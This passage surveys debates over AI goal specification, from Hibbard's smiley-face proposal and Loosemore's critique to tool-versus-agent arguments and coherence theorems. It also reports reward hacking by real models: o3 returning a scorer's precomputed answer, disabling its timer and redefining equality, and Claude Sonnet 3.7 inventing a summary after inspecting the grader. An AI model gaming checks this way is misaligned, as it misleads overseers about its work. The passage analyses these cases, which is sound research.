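Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to give machines emotions instead of rules. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics magazine, Hibbard (2001) rejected laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligence might look for loopholes, as a lawyer would.

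Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into a much more capable learning machine, where it would work like an innate emotion. Human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing, and unhappiness would discourage it. He warned against reducing people's happiness to a single number, because a machine rewarded for average happiness might learn behaviour that kills unhappy people.

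Yudkowsky attacked Hibbard's criterion on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003. He said that an imaginary happiness drug would satisfy it, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard (2003) quoted the message in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* and replied that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

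By 2006, Yudkowsky had replaced the mannequins with smiley faces in his draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The draft used Hibbard's proposal as an example of a technical failure, meaning code that does not do what its author thinks it does. If a neural network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones also counted a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, a superintelligence hard-wired to that network might tile the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected to being the example. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had picked Hibbard because Hibbard had published his.

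In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that engineers can train even a simple network to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one, as face-recognition systems of the time suggested. He also argued that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a person.

The charge of contradiction treats two parts of the machine as one. The planner predicts what each action would lead to, and the recogniser, which Hibbard proposed to hard-wire, scores those predictions. The planner can correctly classify a tiny plastic face as not a person and still build trillions of them if the recogniser gives them a high score. Similarly, a student who discovers that the grading software only counts keywords can fill an essay with them and still know what a good essay is.

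Hibbard's point about training is better, because it concerns whether the recogniser would make the mistake at all. Yudkowsky argued in a 2011 paper that even a million labelled images would not guarantee that the network excluded every object a superintelligence could build to trigger it. Even if the network did exclude them all, he argued, the machine would still fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

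Hibbard later admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that an AI built to his design would maximise its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. This error is very close to the first example in Yudkowsky's 2003 message, a happiness drug, which would modify humans in the same way. Hibbard still rejected the claim about smiley faces and called it moot. His complaint about that lurid illustration was reasonable, but Yudkowsky was right about the proposal nine years before Hibbard agreed.

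### Loosemore's logic engine

Loosemore, who taught at Wells College in New York State and had worked in both physics and AI, went further and argued that this whole class of scenarios is incoherent. He made the argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The nanny of the title is an AI with the goal of making humans happy, which it pursues by forcing everyone onto a dopamine drip. Loosemore posted a longer version of the paper to LessWrong in 2015.

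He first argued that the people who tell these stories picture one particular kind of machine, which he named the Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as statements built from symbols with clear meanings, and it derives new statements by rules. Its goals are also explicit statements, and it picks whatever action has the highest expected utility. If one of those goal statements is subtly wrong, no other part of the machine can correct it.

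Loosemore also objected to what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The storytellers assume that once the machine has concluded that the drip is the best plan, it will never consider that its reasoning might be wrong, even when its programmers are shouting at it to stop. His best evidence that people really assumed this was a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, and Louie Helm, which compared a superintelligence to a genie that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values".

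Loosemore argued that such a superintelligence would be incoherent. It would know that it is fallible, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short for lack of time. Yet its design would compel it to act as if it were infallible. Loosemore could not believe that any highly intelligent system would tolerate this contradiction. The LessWrong version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, added that an AI that ignores an enormous inconsistency about dopamine has presumably ignored others throughout its development, which makes it hard to see how it could have become superintelligent.

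Loosemore proposed an alternative design called swarm relaxation, in which very many simple elements, most with no clear meaning of their own, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Neural networks are the closest existing systems. The goal would also consist of many weak constraints, so an absurd reading of "make people happy" would conflict with thousands of other things the system had learned about people. Loosemore counted humans, about seven billion of them, as swarm relaxation systems, and said that no logic engine had human-level intelligence.

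He ended by predicting that if anybody built a powerful logic engine, it would notice the contradiction in its own design and rebuild itself as a swarm relaxation system. It would do this for its own stability, whatever it thought of human values, and people would be safer as a side effect.

Part of Loosemore's case concerned code that makes an AI check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but he warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire anybody's brain without checking first. He argued that its designers need only rank efficiency below the duty to ask. This is a fair objection to the scenario as Yudkowsky described it, but the designers must still define "ask" so that a misleading question, or a question to a frightened programmer,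 does not count.

Loosemore's diagnosis also doesn't account for Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine, which gets its goal from a trained neural network, the kind of component Loosemore recommended. That machine is dangerous because a powerful planner searches for whatever scores highest on a fixed measure, and this can happen whether the measure is a logical formula or a network.

### How LessWrong received him

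Loosemore had published a shorter form of the argument before 2014, and Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, answered it on LessWrong in September 2013. Bensinger's essay received 121 points and nearly 500 comments. Loosemore joined the discussion and soon complained that readers were voting his comments down so fast that they sank to the bottom of the page or disappeared. He was told that the site automatically collapses any comment with a score of −4 or lower, that some of Yudkowsky's comments had collapsed too, and that voters probably disliked his histrionic tone.

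Yudkowsky had called Loosemore an idiot in the same thread. Another user looked up Loosemore's publications, found them unimpressive, and decided it was safe to ignore whatever he wrote. But the AI developer Phil Goetz named Loosemore as one of the people Yudkowsky should listen to most.

After Loosemore posted the long version in 2015, he reported losing a net 13 points of karma within a couple of days. But he also called most of the comments constructive and said they had given him material for at least two more papers. So readers dismissed his argument but also engaged with it a good deal, and Bensinger debated him at length both on his own blog and on the forum.

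Loosemore was not easy to argue with either. One reader of the 2013 exchange found him repeatedly complaining that Bensinger had missed his point, and could not find a place where he addressed Bensinger's. In 2015 a commenter made a good objection, accusing him of using "benevolence" in two senses. Loosemore called the comment rude and incoherent and said it did not merit his time. His tone may explain some of the votes, but it has no bearing on whether the scenarios he criticised are plausible.

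### A machine that knows and doesn't care

Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" describes someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody built this one to hate him. The remaining possibility is that it understood what he meant but didn't care.

Under the orthogonality thesis, a more intelligent machine will understand human wishes better, but it will still choose by the criteria its programmers gave it at the start. MIRI's technical research agenda made the same point by noting that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to abhor contraceptives.

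Against the proposal to make "do what we mean" the goal, Bensinger argued that somebody would have to write this instruction into the first, weak version of the AI, which would not yet understand it. The finished superintelligence could explain how to write it properly, but by then it would be too late. He also thought a self-improving machine would tend to get smarter without getting kinder, because intelligence is useful for almost any goal and benevolence for very few.

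One of the first LessWrong commenters to reply to Loosemore in 2015 imagined that programmers had written a definition of benevolence called B001, when what people really want is B002. The commenter asked why an AI programmed to maximise B001 would switch to B002, even after working out that B001 was a mistake. Another reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, argued that when the programmers protest, Yudkowsky's imagined AI listens to them, understands them and updates its beliefs, but none of this changes what it does.

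This resolves the supposed contradiction. An AI that knows it is fallible has a reason to double-check whether the dopamine drip really maximises B001, but its fallibility gives it no reason to care about B002. When questioned, Loosemore explained that his "doctrine" was only shorthand for an AI that knows its programming is bad and has to follow it anyway. An AI like that has a goal its makers regret, but it holds no inconsistent beliefs.

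Bensinger's essay also has a weakness that took a decade to become visible. He assumed that programmers must fix the goal before the machine understands language. If the machine understands ordinary English while it is still weak and correctable, the programmers can consult it about their goals at no great risk, and "by then it is too late" no longer follows.

### Barnett's missing middle

Matthew Barnett built his argument on roughly this point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He started from a dispute that had become repetitive. Critics said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, plainly understood human values, so MIRI had been wrong. MIRI's defenders said that MIRI had always expected AI to understand human values and had worried about whether it would care about them. Barnett thought both sides were skipping a step between understanding and caring.

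The step is easiest to see in the formula for the expected utility of an action *a*, which is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, with P for probability and U for the score. Human values can enter in three ways:

- **Understanding.** The model of the world behind P includes an accurate account of what people value.
- **A usable function.** The designers have a U that they can inspect and query, and that ranks outcomes about as well as a person would.
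- **Caring.** The agent's choices really do maximise that U.

A machine that understands what people value may still lie about it or say nothing, so its understanding alone does not give people a function they can use to judge outcomes. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to providing such a function. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer, and it usually followed the intent of an instruction instead of its literal words. He said explicitly that this did not show that GPT-4 cared about human values.

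Barnett then argued that MIRI had expected a usable objective function to be hard to get. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. As fictional depictions of AI go, he said, "this is pretty realistic". He explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. The fault there is in the objective, and an AI that cared about its instructions would make the flood worse. Barnett concluded that one of two hard problems had turned out easier than MIRI expected, so it should become somewhat more optimistic.

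Yudkowsky did not accept this. In 2024 he added a note to his old essay about a wish-granting device, saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of what has to be put into a machine's preferences, and that a superintelligence would have no trouble predicting human values. He argued that even a perfect black box for judging outcomes would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything in particular. The box must also exist physically, and if it is a human with a button, the AI may get the same result by drugging the human or seizing the button. Barnett answered that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, and that people can use other AI tools to help the judge stay in control.

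Bensinger argued that it should be harder to make an AI care about what people want than to make it understand what they want. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, he said, because an AI that reasons badly will fail at both chemistry and economics, whereas one with the wrong preferences can excel at both. 1a3orn, who reviewed the foom debate, objected that training bites back just as hard against bad behaviour if the trainers choose to penalise it. Bensinger replied that training acts only on behaviour. Suppose the trainers want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but it really wants to calculate digits of pi. It will pass every test if it believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get what it wants.

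Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would reach GPT-3's or GPT-4's command of language so early, before it could match humans in general science. He called this an update to some of their models. In 2010, Yudkowsky had replied "Well said" to a LessWrong commenter who guessed that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

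A year later Barnett admitted that he had worded his essay carelessly, and restated it more simply. He said that around 2015 people on LessWrong commonly expected a general AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly to its logical extreme, and that language models mostly don't behave that way. One reviewer of the essay agreed that "we" had changed views between about 2007 and 2023, and complained that commenters had attacked Barnett for claims he did not make.

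Barnett's reading of the old texts is more convincing than his opponents acknowledged, but his claim about GPT-4 has the same gap that Yudkowsky found in Hibbard's recogniser. Suppose a model judges outcomes as well as a person does, except that one plan in every 10,000 is a terrible one that it rates as the best imaginable. Someone who asks it about ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of encountering such an error. An optimiser that searches a million plans for the highest score will find around a hundred of these errors and choose one. A function that is good enough to consult may therefore be unsafe to maximise, and the problem MIRI described was always about maximising.

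### What current systems do

The way companies now specify values would have surprised most people in the 2013 debate. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a document that explains in ordinary English how the model should behave and why. Nobody translates it into a formal utility function. The method depends on the model reading words like "honest" and "harm" roughly as a person would. Loosemore's view of context predicts the method's success much better than the story of the broom does.

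Models that companies trained heavily to solve problems provided evidence that understanding an instruction is not enough to make a model follow it as intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described how OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tasks. Asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the function that measured the real running time. On another task, it redefined what "equal" means so that its answer would always match the correct one. These are small-scale versions of the smiley face example, because the scorer accepted something worthless and the model found a way to produce it.

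METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan in the first case adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect on how often it planned to cheat. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

Older programs that exploited a scoring rule could not understand what their designers intended. The standard example is an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners without any idea of what a race is. Lack of understanding doesn't explain o3's exploits. But on some tasks o3 reliably said that its exploit was what the user intended, and METR thought models might treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. Cheating was also rare in most settings. METR found it in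 0.7 percent of runs on a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function.

Models from other companies show the same pattern as OpenAI's. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something that nobody wanted. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article. Every leading model they tested exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. The companies' training differs in too many other ways to tell whether Anthropic's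 constitution explains the Claude models' lower rates.

Two of their results bear directly on Loosemore's argument. They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and found that this training raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent. They also varied how long models thought before acting. Every model cheated more at high effort than at low effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of the six. More thinking should have reduced the cheating if context and second thoughts corrected a bad goal. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no thinking as with a lot of it.

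*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found in a coding experiment that visible cheating appeared only in models that could also, when asked directly, reason about the evaluator and the gap between its score and the real task. The result comes from a single environment, but it is some evidence against the idea, shared by Hibbard and Loosemore, that a system which games its goal must have failed to understand something.

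OpenAI also disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 in which its agents did things that nobody had asked them to do. Because these cases come from real use, they are more worrying than laboratory tests. They are also harder to interpret, because an agent that misreads an instruction can produce the same record as one that understands it and disregards it.

### Verdicts on the separate claims

Loosemore's forecast about architecture came true. In 2015 he wrote that logic engines would always remain less intelligent than humans, and that systems made of weak constraints would far surpass the AI of the day. Others already shared this view, three years after AlexNet. Modern networks fit his description only loosely, because he expected a system that makes no explicit calculation of utility. Companies train their models by computing a numerical score and adjusting the network to raise it. The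 single explicit goal he expected to disappear is now part of the training process, where METR suspects models learn to cheat.

Loosemore was also right that context can correct a literal reading, at least for everyday instructions. GPT-4 should have surprised anyone who found the broom realistic in 2017 more than it surprised his readers. He deserves some credit for his reasoning too, since the correction does seem to come from everything else the network has learned about people. However, people on LessWrong did not learn this from him. Barnett argued from GPT-4's behaviour and did not mention Loosemore.

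Loosemore's charge of incoherence failed. He held that a system that knows its plan conflicts with its makers' intentions, and pursues it anyway, could never become highly intelligent. o3 was among the most capable models in the world when METR got ten responses in a row from it saying that its plan was not what the user wanted. Loosemore's claim that swarm relaxation systems would be "inherently stable" has also failed, if neural networks are the closest thing to them that anyone has built.

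Loosemore's prediction of self-repair is harder to test strictly, because nobody has built the logic engine he had in mind and companies do not let their models redesign themselves freely. The limited evidence points against it. o3 did not stop cheating when it recognised that it was doing so, and developers had to fix the problem by patching scoring code and changing the training. Loosemore used the prediction as a reason not to worry, but it is a very weak one.

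MIRI's defenders were right that knowing what people want is separate from acting on it, and they said so before any system existed to test the claim. Their literal-minded genie was a poor forecast of general AI systems. Most of the error lies in Barnett's middle step, since a usable account of human values came sooner and more easily than MIRI's writings suggested. Bensinger has conceded the point about timing. How often a capable system will have this knowledge and not act on it is still an open question. The rate for o3 in 2025 ranged from fewer than one run in a hundred on METR's broad set of tasks to every run on one of its research tasks.

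## Objections to the single-minded agent

The early argument for AI risk assumes that a superintelligence will act in the world on its own, and that all its actions will serve one goal. Either assumption could fail without the other. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky raised the possibility that such a system might only give advice. Several later writers doubted that intelligence makes a system consistent. If they are right, a system could act on its own without pursuing any particular goal.

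### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to assess the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend the institute. One of his main objections was that it neglected the difference between an agent, which acts by itself, and a tool, which answers or advises and leaves the acting to people.

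His example was Google Maps. It scores many possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps isn't trying to bring about any outcome, so it has no reason to trick anybody.

Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A. The tool instead summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, its probable results and which other actions scored well. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, as he thought they could in most or all modern software. He therefore thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI [artificial general intelligence] will work".

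Karnofsky's tool differed from the "oracle" that the institute's writers sometimes discussed, which they imagined as an agent with dangerous goals, locked in a box and made to answer questions. The tool had no goals, so it didn't need to be confined.

Karnofsky cared about the distinction between tools and agents because he had so little faith in agents. He thought the chance of disaster from a Friendly agent designed by the institute would still be above 90 percent even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. His reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. With a tool, people could ask what would happen if they gave an agent a certain goal, and change the goal before any agent existed. He argued that the institute was making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging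 people to build agents.

Karnofsky expected some people to object that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that such a program must be an agent. He saw no reason why a tool could not go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. Others had told him that a tool would need to go out and collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it was given and list for its users what other data would be useful. The objection that has lasted best is that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky thought that anyone greedy enough to do this would not apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures against such people.

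### A warm reception and a firm no

LessWrong readers liked the post, which has 329 points, more than twice the score of Yudkowsky's reply. One reader called it an "excellent critique" and opened a separate thread, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, so that the argument about tools would get the attention it deserved. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute and had read a draft, said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed" in clear writing. He put the one about tools in the incorrect group, before the institute had published an answer to it.

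Yudkowsky responded a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, thanking Karnofsky for a "rare gift" but disputing his proposal. He argued that a programmer has to replace the English phrase "show the user a plan" with a criterion for choosing what to show. If the program picks whichever explanation makes the user's beliefs most accurate, it is already choosing its words by predicting how people will react to them. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that the patient will kill himself if told he will certainly die soon, so it tells him that. The statement proves accurate, and his death gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program that instead judged its answers by how good the outcome would be might tell the patient a useful lie.

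People also could not always check a tool's advice. The chess computer Deep Blue chose a move by searching billions of positions, more than a person could review. A tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and its users would have to trust its prediction of the protein's shape.

Yudkowsky also denied that software normally works like Google Maps. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and high-frequency trading programs place orders without a person approving each action. He argued that people notice the programs that need their approval and forget the rest.

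In the comments, Karnofsky tried to be more exact. He proposed a program that would calculate the best plan for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, then print the plan in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe and then carry them out by other means. Yudkowsky answered that people could not learn from such a printed plan what would happen to them, because AIXI predicts its sense data with an enormous mixture of programs and nobody can tell what any of them represents. One program might model the world as atoms and another as something no physicist would recognise.

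This was his strongest point, and it applies to far more ordinary systems than AIXI. Karnofsky's safety case relied on people being able to inspect the calculation. Neural networks, which he was not thinking about in 2012, make that very hard.

Other writers argued that tool AIs would become agents. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 LessWrong post, argues that if a program is asked for the best plan using its owner's resources, the most useful resource will be the program itself, so the best plan will be to let it act. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that the shift doesn't depend on the AI scheming, partly because human review is slow. If review takes half the time in a process, making the AI ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.8 (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)), and an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed. A competitor who drops the review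 gets the full factor of ten.

Pairing a human with a program may not improve the result. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 they increasingly lost games by overruling it or clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also do everything a tool can, since it can limit itself to talking.

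### Chatbots came first and agents followed

General-purpose AI reached the public as something to consult, with ChatGPT answering questions and its users taking any action. In April 2023, the EA Forum post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked which side had been right. One respondent thought both sides were "fairly wrong", because the new systems were much more general than the tool camp had expected and yet "extremely non-agentic". This respondent had assumed that a system would need agency to become so capable. Another was confident that companies would build agents unless they coordinated not to, but said this view would prove very wrong if the best systems in five years were still basically autocomplete and could not carry out long series of actions without people.

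The answer came in less than five years. By late 2026, AI agents were doing hours-long research tasks on their own, and OpenAI was disclosing cases of agents doing things nobody had asked for. This makes one user's comment on the LessWrong copy of the question look right. The user had credited Karnofsky with describing something like generative AI so early, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because companies were turning their models into agents as fast as they could.

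Karnofsky was right that a system can be generally capable without acting as an agent. Yudkowsky had written in an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quotes, that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". A chatbot that passes law exams but takes no initiative is more surprising on that view than on Karnofsky's. But Karnofsky was wrong that tools would remain the default, and the reason was more ordinary than the power-hungry programmer he had imagined. Companies make their AIs agentic because customers want it, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book.

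The tools that arrived also differed from the one Karnofsky had pictured, a program that scores its options and displays the scores for inspection. A language model produces text, and its developers can't directly see which options it considered or why it preferred one. Chatbots also flatter their users, although Karnofsky saw no reason to expect manipulation from a system with nothing to gain. So even in the years when AI mostly gave advice, it was less safe than he had expected.

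In the same post, Karnofsky made a bolder forecast, giving a better than 90 percent chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He noted that programmers judged Siri's intelligence by how helpful it was, so good behaviour might come with competence. To some extent it did, but o3's cheating clearly shows that a model can be competent without behaving well.

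Karnofsky gave up most of this within three years. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016, is unusually frank about how. In 2012 he assumed that any important topic has experts somewhere. Since none endorsed MIRI, he concluded that they must have good counterarguments, which he guessed were about tools. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues had no counterarguments and were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious.

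The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 changed Karnofsky's mind the most. He had predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan the book. Instead, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning machines with human values was a problem, and Karnofsky found the critics he read unpersuasive. None of the researchers among those critics used his argument about tools, which lowered his confidence that it mattered at all.

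The silence of AI researchers is odd evidence against a technical argument. It showed that his theory about the researchers was wrong, but they may never have considered tools at all. His better reason was that reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. In 2012 he had recognized both possibilities but thought them unlikely. By the time he gave these reasons, he was directing grants towards AI risk, and he still believed that tools had some potential.

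### The money pump

The second half of the premise is that all of an agent's actions will serve one consistent ranking of outcomes. Omohundro expected a machine to repair any inconsistency that would leave it going in circles, like the driver in his example who keeps travelling between three cities.

The money pump illustrates the same argument with a series of trades. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in the mountains to one by the sea, the sea to the city, and the city to the mountains, and will pay $10 to exchange any holiday for one it prefers. It starts with a ticket to the mountains. A trader offers the city for $10, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers the sea for another $10, and finally the mountains for another $10. The agent has its old ticket back and is $30 poorer, and the trader can start again. An agent that ranks the three holidays without a cycle is safe from this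 trader.

The argument then moves from the absence of cycles to the much stronger claim that an agent nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility. People worried about AI often went further and concluded that it would pursue some goal in the world, gathering resources as it went.

Rohin Shah challenged this last step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). His example is a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact history of twitches and 0 to every other history. A similar function can be written for any behaviour, so knowing that a system maximises *some* utility function doesn't help predict what it will do. Even the traveller with three tickets is coherent if it values having made all those exchanges. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts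 this point and treats whether AIs will in fact become more coherent as a separate question.

Shah later gave a simpler reason for suspicion. In a world with no uncertainty, the theorem amounts to little more than the claim that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and nobody should expect to derive human extinction from that.

His claim was about the argument, and he did not predict that AI would lack goals. He thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, and progress in reinforcement learning later made him more confident of this. Few people disputed his logic, but a year later he felt that the community still did not really believe it.

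The best replies change the argument. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, held that these arguments still describe a pressure on AI systems, even if they are not a proof. Defenders of Yudkowsky's version argue that reinforcement learning scores a system by what it achieves, so strategies that run in circles score poorly and training eliminates the tendency to use them. This argument is sensible, but it depends on how companies train their systems rather than on the theorem, so it takes experiments to find out whether training produces one steady goal.

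In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent which can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. People in AI safety had been citing this as an established result for about fifteen years. The famous theorems derive a utility function from a list of conditions on preferences. One condition is completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them.

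A person may be unable to rank a job in Paris against a job in Tokyo, and still be unable to when the Paris job pays $1,000 less, even though she prefers the better-paid Paris job to the worse-paid one. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give Tokyo the same utility as each Paris job, which would make the two Paris jobs equal. A trader might try to exploit her by moving her from the better-paid Paris job to Tokyo, and then from Tokyo to the worse-paid Paris job. She can protect herself by never accepting an option that she ranks below one she has already turned down. This rule blocks the second trade without giving her a utility function.

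Some readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since the people who used the phrase meant a loose family of results about agents that avoid defeating themselves. They may be right about the phrase, but Omohundro's argument has the same problem under either definition, because a machine that fixed every weakness a trader could exploit might still be far from a coherent optimiser.

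### Many services, or a hot mess

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI might be a large collection of services instead of a single-minded agent. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources. Some would develop new services, so AI could improve AI without any one system improving itself. This extended Karnofsky's idea of AI as a tool to a whole economy of services. Drexler was right that companies would automate AI research piece by piece, and a coding agent that finishes its job and stops is similar to one of his services. He was less accurate about specialisation, since the same few general models now do most of these jobs.

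In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, which holds that entities become *less* coherent as they become more intelligent, so that it gets harder to describe what they do by a single goal. He asked one group of people to rank various animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. These rankings are impressions, and they may reflect how much people know about the things they rank. For example, a beetle may seem coherent to people who have given little thought to its behaviour.

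Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the hypothesis into something one can measure in language models. Sohl-Dickstein was among them. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error in its average behaviour, such as a tendency to choose one particular wrong answer. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They then defined

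error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

which runs from 0, when all the errors are consistent, to 1, when they are all scatter. The first two models below have the same total error.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence | Error after averaging 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 8.25 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 3.00 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

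Model A mostly makes the same mistake every time. If it were powerful, it would pose the danger described in the early argument, because it would push steadily in a wrong direction. Model B makes a different mistake on each attempt. Averaging eight independent answers divides the variance by eight but does not change the bias, so it removes 70 percent of B's error and less than a fifth of A's. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern on a real model, OpenAI's o4-mini, with averages of up to 32 answers.

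The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on repairing real software, and on questions about AI safety. They also included small models trained for the study to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface by moving downhill.

The clearest result was that, in every setting, a larger share of the models' error came from inconsistency when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. Allowing models more time to think slightly reduced the share of error due to inconsistency for all of them except Sonnet 4. When asked about being disconnected,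 Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would consistently resist disconnection.

The results for scale are mixed, and the abstract of the current version calls the effect "experiment dependent". Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose noisily with size. In the downhill experiment, it rose clearly with size. The larger models there had learned their target more quickly than they had learned to keep moving toward it.

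Hägele and colleagues' measurements do not fully support their conclusion that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. Model C in the table has half the variance of model A but four times the error-incoherence. In the downhill experiment, both bias and variance fell as the models grew, but bias fell faster.

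The measure also does not detect the kind of single-mindedness that should worry people most. The coding test counts how many automatic checks a program passes, so a model that consistently games the checks passes them all and is recorded as making no errors. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They believe that their tasks measured what they were supposed to, but they worry that where a training objective is badly specified, as it was when o3 rewrote its own timer, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

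Critics also offer a general reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves through a vast space of possible states, and almost none of the systems possible in such a space optimise for a fixed goal. This is true, but almost none of them can repair software either, and companies spend heavily to find the rare ones that can. Rarity alone therefore does not show that companies won't build such an optimiser.

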